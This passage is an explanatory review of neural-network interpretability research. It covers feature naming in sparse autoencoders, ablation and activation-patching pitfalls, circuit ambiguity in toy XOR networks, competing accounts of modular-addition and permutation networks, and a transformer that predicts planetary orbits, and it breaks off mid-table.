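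All sixteen null features, four per layer, failed the enrichment test, and none scored above 1.2. They were random directions, scrambled or noisy copies of a highly enriched feature, and features that were almost never active. Wu concedes that this suite "tests little". The noisy copies should have been near misses, but they kept almost none of the originals' enrichment, which was between 137 and 187. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of misleading features, rejecting them all would be compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 17%.

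Next came a consequence test. If a feature helps the model predict "court", removing it should harm the prediction of "court" more than the prediction of other tokens. Wu subtracted each feature's contribution from the model's activity and calculated

S = (ΔL for the concept − ΔL for other tokens) / standard error

where ΔL is the increase in the model's prediction error. A name counted as supported if S was above 1.96 and the concept's own error had risen. Each feature had up to three matched controls, which were features from the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly but had different names. Removing a control should do no special harm to the first feature's concept.

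Wu could not test 195 of the 600 features, because 191 had tokens that were too rare in the final set of passages and four had no suitable control. Removal supported the names of 45% of the remaining 405 features, compared with 0.5% for the controls. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 29 to 58 percentage points, and the difference was positive in all four layers. Enrichment is therefore informative about what a feature does. Removal supported 55% of the names among the most enriched features.

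Of the 191 untestable features, 118 shared one concept, "send", the end of the name Townsend. It occurred 140 times in the passages used for naming, all in a single article, and never in the passages used for testing. If every feature too rare to test counts as unsupported, the 45% falls to 31%.

Wu wrote down the main comparison in advance but revised the analysis after seeing a first run, which supported 46% of names and 7% of controls. The revision barely changed the headline figure but lowered the control rate. Using only the first control gives a rate of 2%, so part of the fall comes from a new rule that a majority of a feature's controls had to pass.

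### What a failed removal test means

The other 55% of names may be wrong about what the features do, or the test may have missed real effects. To check the test's sensitivity, Wu used positive controls, directions that should affect the concept. For each token, Wu calculated the gradient of the token's score, which is the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest, and removed that direction from the model's activity.

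| Model and layer | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong relative effect |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters, layer 4 | 79% | 0% |
| 160 million parameters, layer 8 | 100% | 0% |
| 410 million parameters, layer 8 | 7% | 93% |
| 410 million parameters, layer 16 | 55% | 19% |

In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the positive controls and supported 40% of the enriched features. If real effects are as easy to detect as the positive controls, the true share is about 44% (0.40/0.90), so missed effects explain little of the shortfall. But the positive controls are directions chosen for their influence on the token, so a feature's real effect is probably weaker and easier to miss.

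In the larger model, support is about 50%, but the positive controls often harmed other tokens more than the concept. This may be because a gradient describes the effect of a small change, while removing a whole direction is a large change. Failing the test in that model is therefore weak evidence against a name, but passing is still informative because matched controls almost never passed.

Wu also did the opposite, switching each feature on where it was normally inactive. This supported 65% of the names, including 100 of the 222 that removal had not supported. Only 30% failed both tests. But the second test had no matched controls, so some of its successes may reflect effects that any similar feature would have had.

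Redundancy can also hide a real effect, because other parts of the network may carry the same information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that removing single readable units from a language model barely changed its predictions, and attributes this to "redundancy, not irrelevance". It recommends removing the shared direction from all the units at once.

Other components can also offset a removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to individual attention heads, the units within those layers, in several models. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is already there before the removal. Suppose a feature adds 4 points to the score for "court",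 and a later component always subtracts a quarter of whatever the feature adds. Removing the feature then lowers the score by only 3 points. Of the 81 components that Ahmad and colleagues tested in four models, 52 opposed a key neuron or pair of neurons in this way and 16 reinforced it. Removal can therefore understate a feature's own contribution when later components oppose it, and exaggerate it when they reinforce it.

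Better tests of association would not show whether a feature has the effect its name suggests. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that a feature's activity on ordinary text does not, in general, determine what changing the feature would do. In the Broward County section's example with two copies of x, observation could not reveal the coefficient b, but raising x1 alone by 1 changes the output by exactly b. Raising x1 alone also makes the two copies differ, which ordinary data never does, and changing a feature can likewise put a network into a state that no ordinary text produces.

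In one example from Guo and colleagues, the model Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Removing the feature that ranked first by association barely changed this figure, while removing the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. They picked the example as an illustration after the main analysis, but the general result is similar. When removing a feature had any effect, a gradient calculation predicted its direction in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from the association were right in only 17% to 35%, partly because they used only the last position in the prompt and so predicted no change for a feature that was active only earlier. Anyone with access to a model's weights can calculate the gradient, so there is little reason to rely on association alone.

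### Rates for judging a test

Wu proposes reporting three rates for any test that decides which explanations to accept:

Null acceptance rate = empty candidates accepted / empty candidates tested

Positive acceptance rate = genuine candidates accepted / genuine candidates tested

Consequence agreement rate = accepted candidates supported by an independent test / accepted candidates that the independent test can evaluate

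A low null acceptance rate isn't enough, because a test that rejects everything also has one. The positive rate divided by the null rate is the likelihood ratio from the first section.

Wu's physics experiments illustrate the first two rates. The candidates were simplified descriptions of a physical system, and the test checked whether a description could predict its own future states. A description that sets every state to zero passes perfectly, because zero stays zero. On a benchmark with known answers, the test accepted all 24 genuine descriptions (a rate of 1.00) but also 47 of 72 empty ones (0.65), for a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. After Wu added a check that the description preserved observable quantities, the two tests together accepted all 24 genuine descriptions and none of the empty ones.

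For the enrichment test, the null acceptance rate was 0 and the consequence agreement rate was 0.45. The agreement rate depends on the chosen consequence as well as the names, since it would have been 0.65 if Wu had chosen activation instead of removal. The rate therefore means little without a description of the consequence test.

### A similarity score that ignores the mapping

Researchers also transfer interpretations from one network to another by fitting a mapping that translates one network's activity into the other's. They often support the mapping with a similarity score called linear CKA, which measures whether texts that produce similar activity in one network also do so in the other. Wu tested the score on pairs of Pythia models and pairs of ESM-2 models, which process protein sequences, by randomly rotating each fitted mapping.

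| Mapping | CKA | Fit to held-out activity (R²) | Agreement of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, as fitted | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Language models, rotated | 0.61 | −0.96 | −0.01 |
| Protein models, as fitted | 0.65 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Protein models, rotated | 0.65 | −0.64 | 0.01 |

For the last column, Wu changed the first network's activity at one position, used the mapping to make the corresponding change in the second network, and measured how closely the resulting shifts in the two networks' predictions agreed. All the figures are medians.

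CKA can't detect the rotation because its formula doesn't include the mapping. Similarly, the distances between landmarks on a street map stay the same when someone turns the map. A researcher who used a rotated mapping to transfer feature names to a second model could attach every name to the wrong feature and still report the same CKA as a researcher who used the right mapping.

### One neuron, several meanings

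A feature's name can also depend on which text a researcher happened to search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. The sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels showed characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set on its own would have suggested a clear but different name for the neuron.

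To measure how common this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how they had chosen them. Two annotators judged each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, and in 14% of the sets chosen at random, so finding a pattern is good evidence that the sentences have something in common. But both also found a pattern in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, which is an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons. A pattern is therefore no evidence that a neuron is a more meaningful unit than an arbitrary mixture. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

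Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT's activations are arranged. Sentences from each dataset occupy a separate region, and within it sentences with related meanings lie close together. The most extreme sentences in a dataset along any direction are therefore likely to come from a cluster of similar ones, and the name given to the direction describes that cluster. The annotators also added some error. Two of the six found patterns in fewer than 60% of the sets they judged, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets.

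Some directions did keep their meaning. In 1.9% of pairs of a neuron and a common token, the token became steadily more or less frequent in all four datasets as the neuron's activity rose. If the ordering were random and independent in each dataset, this would happen for about one pair in 13 million.

The obvious remedy is to test a feature's name on several kinds of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one next token may escape the illusion, especially in a varied collection of text, but acknowledges that a neuron could still respond most strongly to one kind of text. Wu's features also had next-token names, and the 118 named after part of "Townsend" show that even such names can depend on a single article.

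### Different seeds, different features

Training the autoencoder introduces another arbitrary choice, the random seed for its starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activity in the same order and changed only this seed. They then used an algorithm to pair each feature in one autoencoder with the best available counterpart in another, once by comparing the weights that detect features and once by comparing the directions that features add to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if both comparisons gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

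Autoencoders trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their features for a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders were larger. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of features still appeared in just one autoencoder. An older design, which limits activity with a penalty instead of fixing the number of active features, gave more consistent results.

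Features that appeared in only one run could have convincing names. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 at predicting where the feature would be active, well above the average of 0.72, but its counterpart in the second autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher using the second seed would probably never have named it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up a model's activity, rather than a list of the features the model uses.

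The unshared features can still be meaningful. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. By a looser matching rule, 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered nearly the same region of the model's activity. The data may determine that region without determining which features describe it, just as locations on a map can be described equally well using north and east or northeast and northwest.

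More training makes features more reproducible, up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already nearly as good as with 500 million, but only 2% of features strictly matched, so a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same features. With 50 million tokens, 29% strictly matched. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

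Training a second autoencoder helps check a name. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the descriptions could still score highly, as with the random networks in the previous section. GPT-5 could tell stable features from unstable ones with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone, because unstable features more often had names about fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. But stability doesn't show that a name is right. Every run in these experiments used the same text, so a feature could reappear each time and still have a name that fits only that text.

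### Plausible highlights and internal circuits

Names and highlights would be a shortcut if plausible explanations usually came from models whose workings are easy to isolate. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared plausibility with ease of isolation in eight versions of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, trained to detect biased sentences in US news. Experts had marked the words that made each sentence biased. Chen and colleagues measured plausibility by how well the models' attention-based scores ranked those words above the others. Each model's best AUC was between 0.54 and 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing.

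Chen and colleagues then looked for a circuit, a part of the network that carries out a particular behaviour. They hid the marked words and restored the original activity of only the 30 most influential attention heads. They then calculated retention, the share of the original score gap between biased and unbiased sentences that this restored. Retention ranged from 3% to 92%, and they found no consistent relationship between it and plausibility. The published figures give a Spearman correlation of −0.31, but with only eight models, the true value could be anything from strongly negative to moderately positive.

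The retention figures are also fragile. The 92% came from a model whose original gap was only 1.6 percentage points, so recovering a tiny amount counted as recovering nearly all of it. Retention also measures how far a few heads can reproduce a decision, not whether the highlighted words caused it. A model could rely on exactly the words the experts marked and still have low retention because it spreads the computation over a hundred heads.

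## Small networks with several valid mechanisms

Researchers who look for circuits study one fixed network and can read every weight in it, but they avoid the problem of choosing among good models only if that network has a single valid explanation, a property called identifiability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested for this property on networks small enough that they could go through the candidate explanations one by one.

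Their first network computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Many combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR. For example, XOR is 1 when at least one input is 1 (the OR gate) and the inputs are not both 1 (the NAND gate). A full explanation has to specify which gates the network uses and which neurons compute them.

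### Starting from the neurons

One strategy is to find a circuit first and then work out what its parts do. Researchers check the circuit by running it without the rest of the network:

circuit error = 1 − share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network agree

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in this way, and 85 had zero error. They then tried to label each neuron in those circuits with a logic gate. A label was valid if some cut-off on the neuron's activity separated the cases where the gate gives 1 from those where it gives 0. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

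A second network of the same size shows how one circuit can have so many readings. The circuit has two neurons in the second hidden layer, here called P and Q, which both feed the output. These are two of its 24 valid readings:

| Part of the circuit | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 when the inputs are equal | 1 only when both inputs are 1 |
| Q | 1 unless both inputs are 1 | 1 when the inputs differ |
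| Output | Reverses P, ignores Q | Copies Q, ignores P |

Both readings are possible because each neuron has three levels of activity. P is least active when the inputs differ, more active when both are 0, and most active when both are 1. A cut-off of 0.151 separates the lowest level from the other two and gives the first reading, while a cut-off of 0.397 separates the highest level and gives the second. An engineer could find either account sensible, but the two differ on which neuron performs the computation.

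The totals overstate the disagreement, because many of the 24 readings differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of values that no input produces. If we ignore those differences, six readings remain.

### Starting from the algorithm

The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and look for neurons that carry it out. Researchers test the match with interchange interventions:

1. Run the algorithm and the network on one input, called the source. Record an intermediate value in the algorithm, such as the result of OR, and the activity of the neurons that supposedly hold it.
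2. Run both on another input, called the base, but overwrite the intermediate value and the neurons' activity with the ones from the source.
3. Compare the two outputs. The score is the share of all source and base pairs for which they agree.

The algorithm that computes XOR by combining OR with NAND outputs 0 for both a base input of (0, 0) and a source input of (1, 1). With the base input, OR is 0 and NAND is 1. Overwriting OR with the source's value of 1 makes both gates 1, so the algorithm outputs 1. The network must also output 1 after the corresponding change to its neurons, even though neither input would normally produce a 1. This is a much harder test than matching the network's ordinary outputs.

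For the first XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found that both had perfect mappings onto neurons, meaning mappings that passed for every pair of inputs. There were 159 in total. For the second network, they tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain length and found twelve perfect mappings, spread across four formulas. Two of those formulas amount to "at least one but not both" and "not (both or neither)", which are the same calculation with the intermediate 0s and 1s swapped. The disagreement about location is harder to dismiss, because either of two neurons could hold the value of OR.

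*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes this kind of ambiguity to overdetermination, where a network contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone. It recommends resolving the ambiguity with more targeted interventions. Restricting the type of explanation helps more with methods that only observe the network.

### Wider networks and more tasks

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second. The counts for the first strategy are too low, because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network.

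Teaching the network several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The counts of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then showed no clear change up to six. The researchers had expected a network trained on more gates to use a smaller part of itself for each one. Language models learn far more tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations for each, but they are also far larger. These experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

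Noisy training data cut the average number of valid circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the number of readings per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400.

The team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last four layers, which have only ten neurons, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Combining any of these with all the earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the full network, so a large network can be ambiguous because a small part of it is. But this doesn't show how ambiguous the large layers are. Méloux and colleagues accept that results from toy networks may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would.

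### Whether one explanation is necessary

Some researchers would be content with several explanations as long as each one helps them predict and control the network. A precedent from physics is the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. On this view, an engineer can use whichever explanation of the XOR network is most convenient.

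Others want stricter criteria. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in the experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They find it more promising to require that an explanation cover all of the network's internal states and justify by experiment whatever it leaves out. That rule would be a harder test for most of the 85 circuits, because the circuit error only measures what a circuit does alone, not what the deleted neurons were doing in the full network.

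### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

Researchers who study language models usually call an interchange intervention "activation patching". Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on the Colosseum sentence but replaces one component's activity with its activity from the Eiffel Tower sentence. If the model now answers "Paris", that component probably carries information about the landmark's location.

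A more precise version replaces only the part of the activity that lies along one direction, v:

patched activity = Colosseum activity + (p_Eiffel − p_Colosseum) · v

Here p is how far each activity extends along v. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this patch can change the answer even if the model never normally uses v to store locations. This happens when v is an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions, one disconnected and one dormant. Activity along the disconnected direction differs between the two sentences but has no effect on any later part of the model. Activity along the dormant direction could change the answer but is the same for both sentences.

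Suppose, with invented numbers, that the value along the disconnected direction is 4 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for the Colosseum, and the value along the dormant direction is 0 for both.

| | Disconnected direction | Dormant direction |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower sentence | 4 | 0 |
| Colosseum sentence | 0 | 0 |
| Colosseum sentence after the patch | 2 | 2 |

The patch moves the activity along both directions at once, so the difference in the disconnected direction changes the dormant direction from 0 to 2. The model may then answer "Paris", but through a pathway that neither sentence activates without the patch.

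Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in a real language model that had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They searched automatically for a direction that changed the answer when patched, and found one in a layer that earlier research had judged to contribute almost nothing. They also found a direction in the running total that each layer reads and adds to. This one seems to carry the information, and further experiments confirmed its role. So patching can find a direction that carries the information, but a changed answer isn't enough to show that it has.

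Other researchers had found that changing a layer's weights could make a language model give a new answer about a fact, whether or not that layer seemed to store the fact. The same mechanism may explain this result, since according to Makelov and colleagues, such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway.

One could object that both directions carry the information but normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because nearly every layer of this type between two communicating parts of a model would have to contain such a pair.

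Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, whose search method the criticism concerned, replied in 2024. One of their arguments, as Méloux and colleagues summarise it, is that the explanations the method finds remain useful because they let people predict and manipulate the model. This is a good defence if the goal is to change the model's answers, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the model normally arrives at "Paris". The formula suggests that they can check this by removing the disconnected part of v and patching along what remains. In the example above, the patch would then do nothing, because the dormant direction has the same value for both sentences.

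### Clocks and pizzas

Two networks can also learn the same arithmetic by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1 because the count starts again after 12. The networks added numbers on a clock with 59 positions.

Earlier research had found a network that places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, as a person might do with a clock. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. They discovered another method, which they call the pizza algorithm, that averages the positions of the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so a network can find the sum from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint.

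The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. This weakness appears in the formulas for the score that each algorithm gives to a candidate answer c:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The number w sets the spacing around the circle. The term that both formulas share is largest when c is the correct sum. The pizza formula's extra term shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle, so the score of the correct answer should depend on the distance between a and b in the pizza algorithm but not in the clock algorithm.

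The scores depended much more on distance in a network without ordinary attention than in one with it. On a scale from 0 (distance accounts for all the variation) to 1 (distance is irrelevant), the values were 0.17 for the network without ordinary attention and 0.85 for the one with it. Attention makes multiplication easy, which the clock algorithm needs, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values.

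Both networks arranged the numbers in circles. Someone who knew only the clock algorithm would have recognised the circles and might have looked no further, even though the circles were no evidence for one method over the other. A good fit could also have misled them. When the team isolated single circles in the pizza network, the clock formula accounted for about 75% of the variation in the network's scores, but the pizza formula accounted for 99%.

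The pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one of its circles and 91.4% with three, because circles with different spacing can make up for each other's weak spots. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that use neither algorithm and place the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

### Two theories about rearrangements

Clock addition is a simple example of what mathematicians call a group, a collection of operations that one can combine and undo. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group. Doing two rearrangements in a row always gives one of the same 120, and a network can learn to predict which one. Two teams studied networks of the same design trained on this task and published different accounts of how the networks work.

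Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, based their account on representation theory, the branch of mathematics that describes groups with matrices (grids of numbers). A representation assigns a matrix to every rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. In this account, the network works in three steps:

1. Look up the matrices of the two inputs.
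2. Multiply them.
3. For each of the 120 candidate answers, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. The correct candidate gets the highest total.

For the representation that mattered most in the main network, the total is one less than the number of objects that the candidate and the correct answer put in the same place. The correct answer scores 4, and a candidate that swaps two of the objects scores 2.

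The evidence for this account was impressive. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores and almost all of the variation in its table of inputs. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the product matrices from the network's internal activity. When they removed the predicted patterns from the output, the network did worse than random guessing, and when they kept only those patterns, its error fell by 70%. But networks trained with different random seeds learned different representations, and different numbers of them.

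*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a simpler mechanism, in which each neuron checks whether the combined rearrangement belongs to a particular coset. A coset is a set of rearrangements that have something in common, such as moving the object in place 1 to place 5.

Suppose the first rearrangement moves the object in place 1 to place 2. The object will end up in place 5 only if the second rearrangement moves whatever is in place 2 to place 5. A neuron can check this by assigning the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five intermediate places. It takes the number for the place whose object the second rearrangement moves to place 5, and subtracts the number for the place where the first one left the object from place 1. If the places match, the result is zero. Otherwise it is positive or negative. Neurons of this type output zero for negative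 values, so a second neuron with the signs reversed covers those cases. If either neuron is active, the object did not end up in place 5. Enough such neurons, covering different pairs of places, identify the answer.

Stander and colleagues found that nearly all neurons had almost constant activity within cosets. In 126 of 128 networks, removing the neurons that did not fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, apart from a trivial case with single numbers.

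Both theories are elegant and use mathematics that an expert on groups would expect. They also largely predict the same outputs. Counting the cosets that a candidate shares with the correct answer means counting the objects that both put in the same place, and the matrix calculation gives that count minus one. High correlations between the outputs and the matrix formula therefore could not show which theory was right. Stander and colleagues concluded that even here it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

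### Interventions that would have worked anyway

Stander and colleagues tried to settle the question by changing the networks in ways that should matter if they use cosets. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (a different team from Zhengxuan Wu's) made the same changes to networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has no smaller groups inside it from which to form useful cosets, so those networks can't be using the coset method.

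| Change to the network | Accuracy, rearrangements | Accuracy, 53-position clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the tables for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the neurons' rule with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

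The changes had the same kind of effect in both columns. For example, noise averaging +1 did more harm than noise averaging −1 in both. If the interventions had failed, that could have counted against the coset theory, but their success was nearly as likely without cosets as with them, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Stander and colleagues gave special weight to the finding that replacing the neurons' usual rule with the absolute value reduced the networks' error, because the matrix theory did not predict it. Wu and colleagues have a more general explanation. The usual rule, which turns negative values into zero, equals (x + |x|)/2. In their account of the network, the x/2 parts add up to zero across neurons, so switching to |x| doubles the scores, which makes a network that is already right more confident.

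### Proofs as tests of explanations

Wu and colleagues found that both earlier theories describe individual neurons correctly but don't explain how the neurons work together. Their own account is easiest to picture with four objects, which one can place at the corners of a tetrahedron. Each rearrangement of the objects then turns or reflects the tetrahedron so that its corners change places. Five objects need five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. In the simplest case, the network has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points, b and b′, and the score of a candidate z is

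score(z) = −Σ (b · Mb′) × max(0, a · b − a · b′)

Here a is a fixed direction shared by all the pairs, and M is the matrix for what remains of z after undoing the two inputs. If z is correct, nothing remains and M leaves every point where it is. The second factor is zero when b and b′ are the same point, so only pairs of different points contribute to the score. For those pairs, b · b′ is −1/4, and the minus sign makes the score positive. If z is wrong, M moves some points onto others, so b · Mb′ becomes 1 for some of these pairs and the score falls.

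This account also explains why networks learned one representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The more common one needs 5 points and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 points and 100 neurons. Wu and colleagues report that the number of points predicts how all the representations rank by frequency, although three in the middle were about equally common, so the match depends mostly on the extremes.

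To test the explanations, the team turned them into proofs of accuracy. A program called a verifier receives a network and an explanation of it, and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the correct answer's score is ahead of the others in the idealised network.
3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
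4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than that limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is false. A bad explanation gives an idealised network too far from the real one, so the verifier can guarantee little or nothing. A good explanation should also save time. In the idealised network for the five-point account, the lead is the same for every pair of inputs, so the verifier calculates it once instead of 14,400 times.

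| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Point-based explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | Not reported |

The 50.4% is an average of two different groups. Of the 100 networks, 45 had a guaranteed accuracy of at least 95%, and most of the others had a guarantee of zero. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that 45 networks did not fit their explanation. In some, the direction a varied between neurons, and in others some pairs of points were missing. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier theories describe, so a researcher who checked only for those properties would not have noticed the difference.

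The guarantee of zero for cosets is limited evidence against the coset explanation, because Wu and colleagues had to translate an informal theory into a verifier. They acknowledge that they may have made overly pessimistic assumptions where the theory left details open. For example, the theory does not specify which numbers a neuron should give to the different cosets, and some choices would make the network fail. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one may only mean that nobody has found a good proof.

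One advantage of proofs over expert judgement is that a guarantee is valid however many attempts came before it. For each network, the team generated several versions of the explanation and kept the one with the highest guarantee. Choosing the most plausible of several explanations would have weakened the evidence, as the calculation with ten explanations showed.

A guarantee of accuracy doesn't show that an explanation is the only one, since another might support an equally good proof. The method also didn't extend easily to other questions. The team could not obtain useful limits on the networks' loss, which also measures their confidence in the right answer. The explanation did not fit 78% of the networks trained on a group of 60 rearrangements of five objects.

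## A model that predicts planetary orbits without Newton's law

Researchers could argue over the clock, pizza and coset explanations because nobody knew in advance how the networks worked. Physicists already know the law behind planetary orbits, so they can check whether a model that predicts orbits accurately has learned that law.

In the early 1600s, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. His ellipses predicted the planets' positions very well but didn't explain why planets follow them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between the planet and the Sun:

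F = G·m1·m2 / r²

Here m1 is the planet's mass, m2 is the Sun's, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Unlike Kepler's ellipses, Newton's law applies to many problems besides orbits.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict planets' next positions from their earlier ones, using 10 million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller. The team then tested whether the transformer relied on anything like Newton's mechanics when learning a new task.

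### The inductive bias probe

A few examples never determine a rule, so every learning method has to favour some ways of generalising over others, a tendency called its inductive bias. A physicist with a few readings from an unfamiliar instrument would probably guess that they depend on mass, distance or speed. Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe tests whether a trained model generalises in terms of the quantities that a given theory treats as fundamental.

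The simplest version uses a counter that moves left or right along a line of five squares. The moves "right, right, left" and the single move "right" leave the counter on the same square, so they lead to the same state. For a network trained to predict legal moves, the probe works like this:

1. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Label 100 sequences of moves according to the square where each one ends.
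3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on those 100 examples.
4. Use the copy to predict labels for other sequences.
5. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all, starting from the original network each time.

Two scores summarise the predictions:

Respecting state (R-IB) = P(same prediction for two sequences, given the same state)

Distinguishing state (D-IB) = 1 − P(same prediction for two sequences, given different states)

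A network that always predicts 1 respects state perfectly but never distinguishes one state from another, so both scores are needed. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

They also applied the probe to the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces. A transformer trained on 20 million games chose a legal move 99.9% of the time, but scored only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. It tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the team fine-tuned Mamba, a different type of network, to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the boards it drew often allowed exactly the same moves as the true ones.

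The transformer's scores are hard to interpret, because an identical network with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet the trained network was much better at learning whether black or white had more pieces (96% accuracy against 75%). Across three tasks of this kind, networks with better combined scores tended to do worse. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores did better, but they give the correlations (0.48 to 0.96) without signs, and the correlations calculated from their published scores are all negative. A low score therefore doesn't show that training taught a network nothing useful about the board.

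An orbit's state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which vary continuously. The team therefore fine-tuned the transformer on simple functions of the state and compared its predictions with those of an "oracle", a model given the true state as input. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state.

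### Five laws of gravity

The force test is easier to interpret. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on the true force at 1% of the positions in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find the law its predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of predictions, which they call galaxies.

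| Predictions | Recovered formula, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
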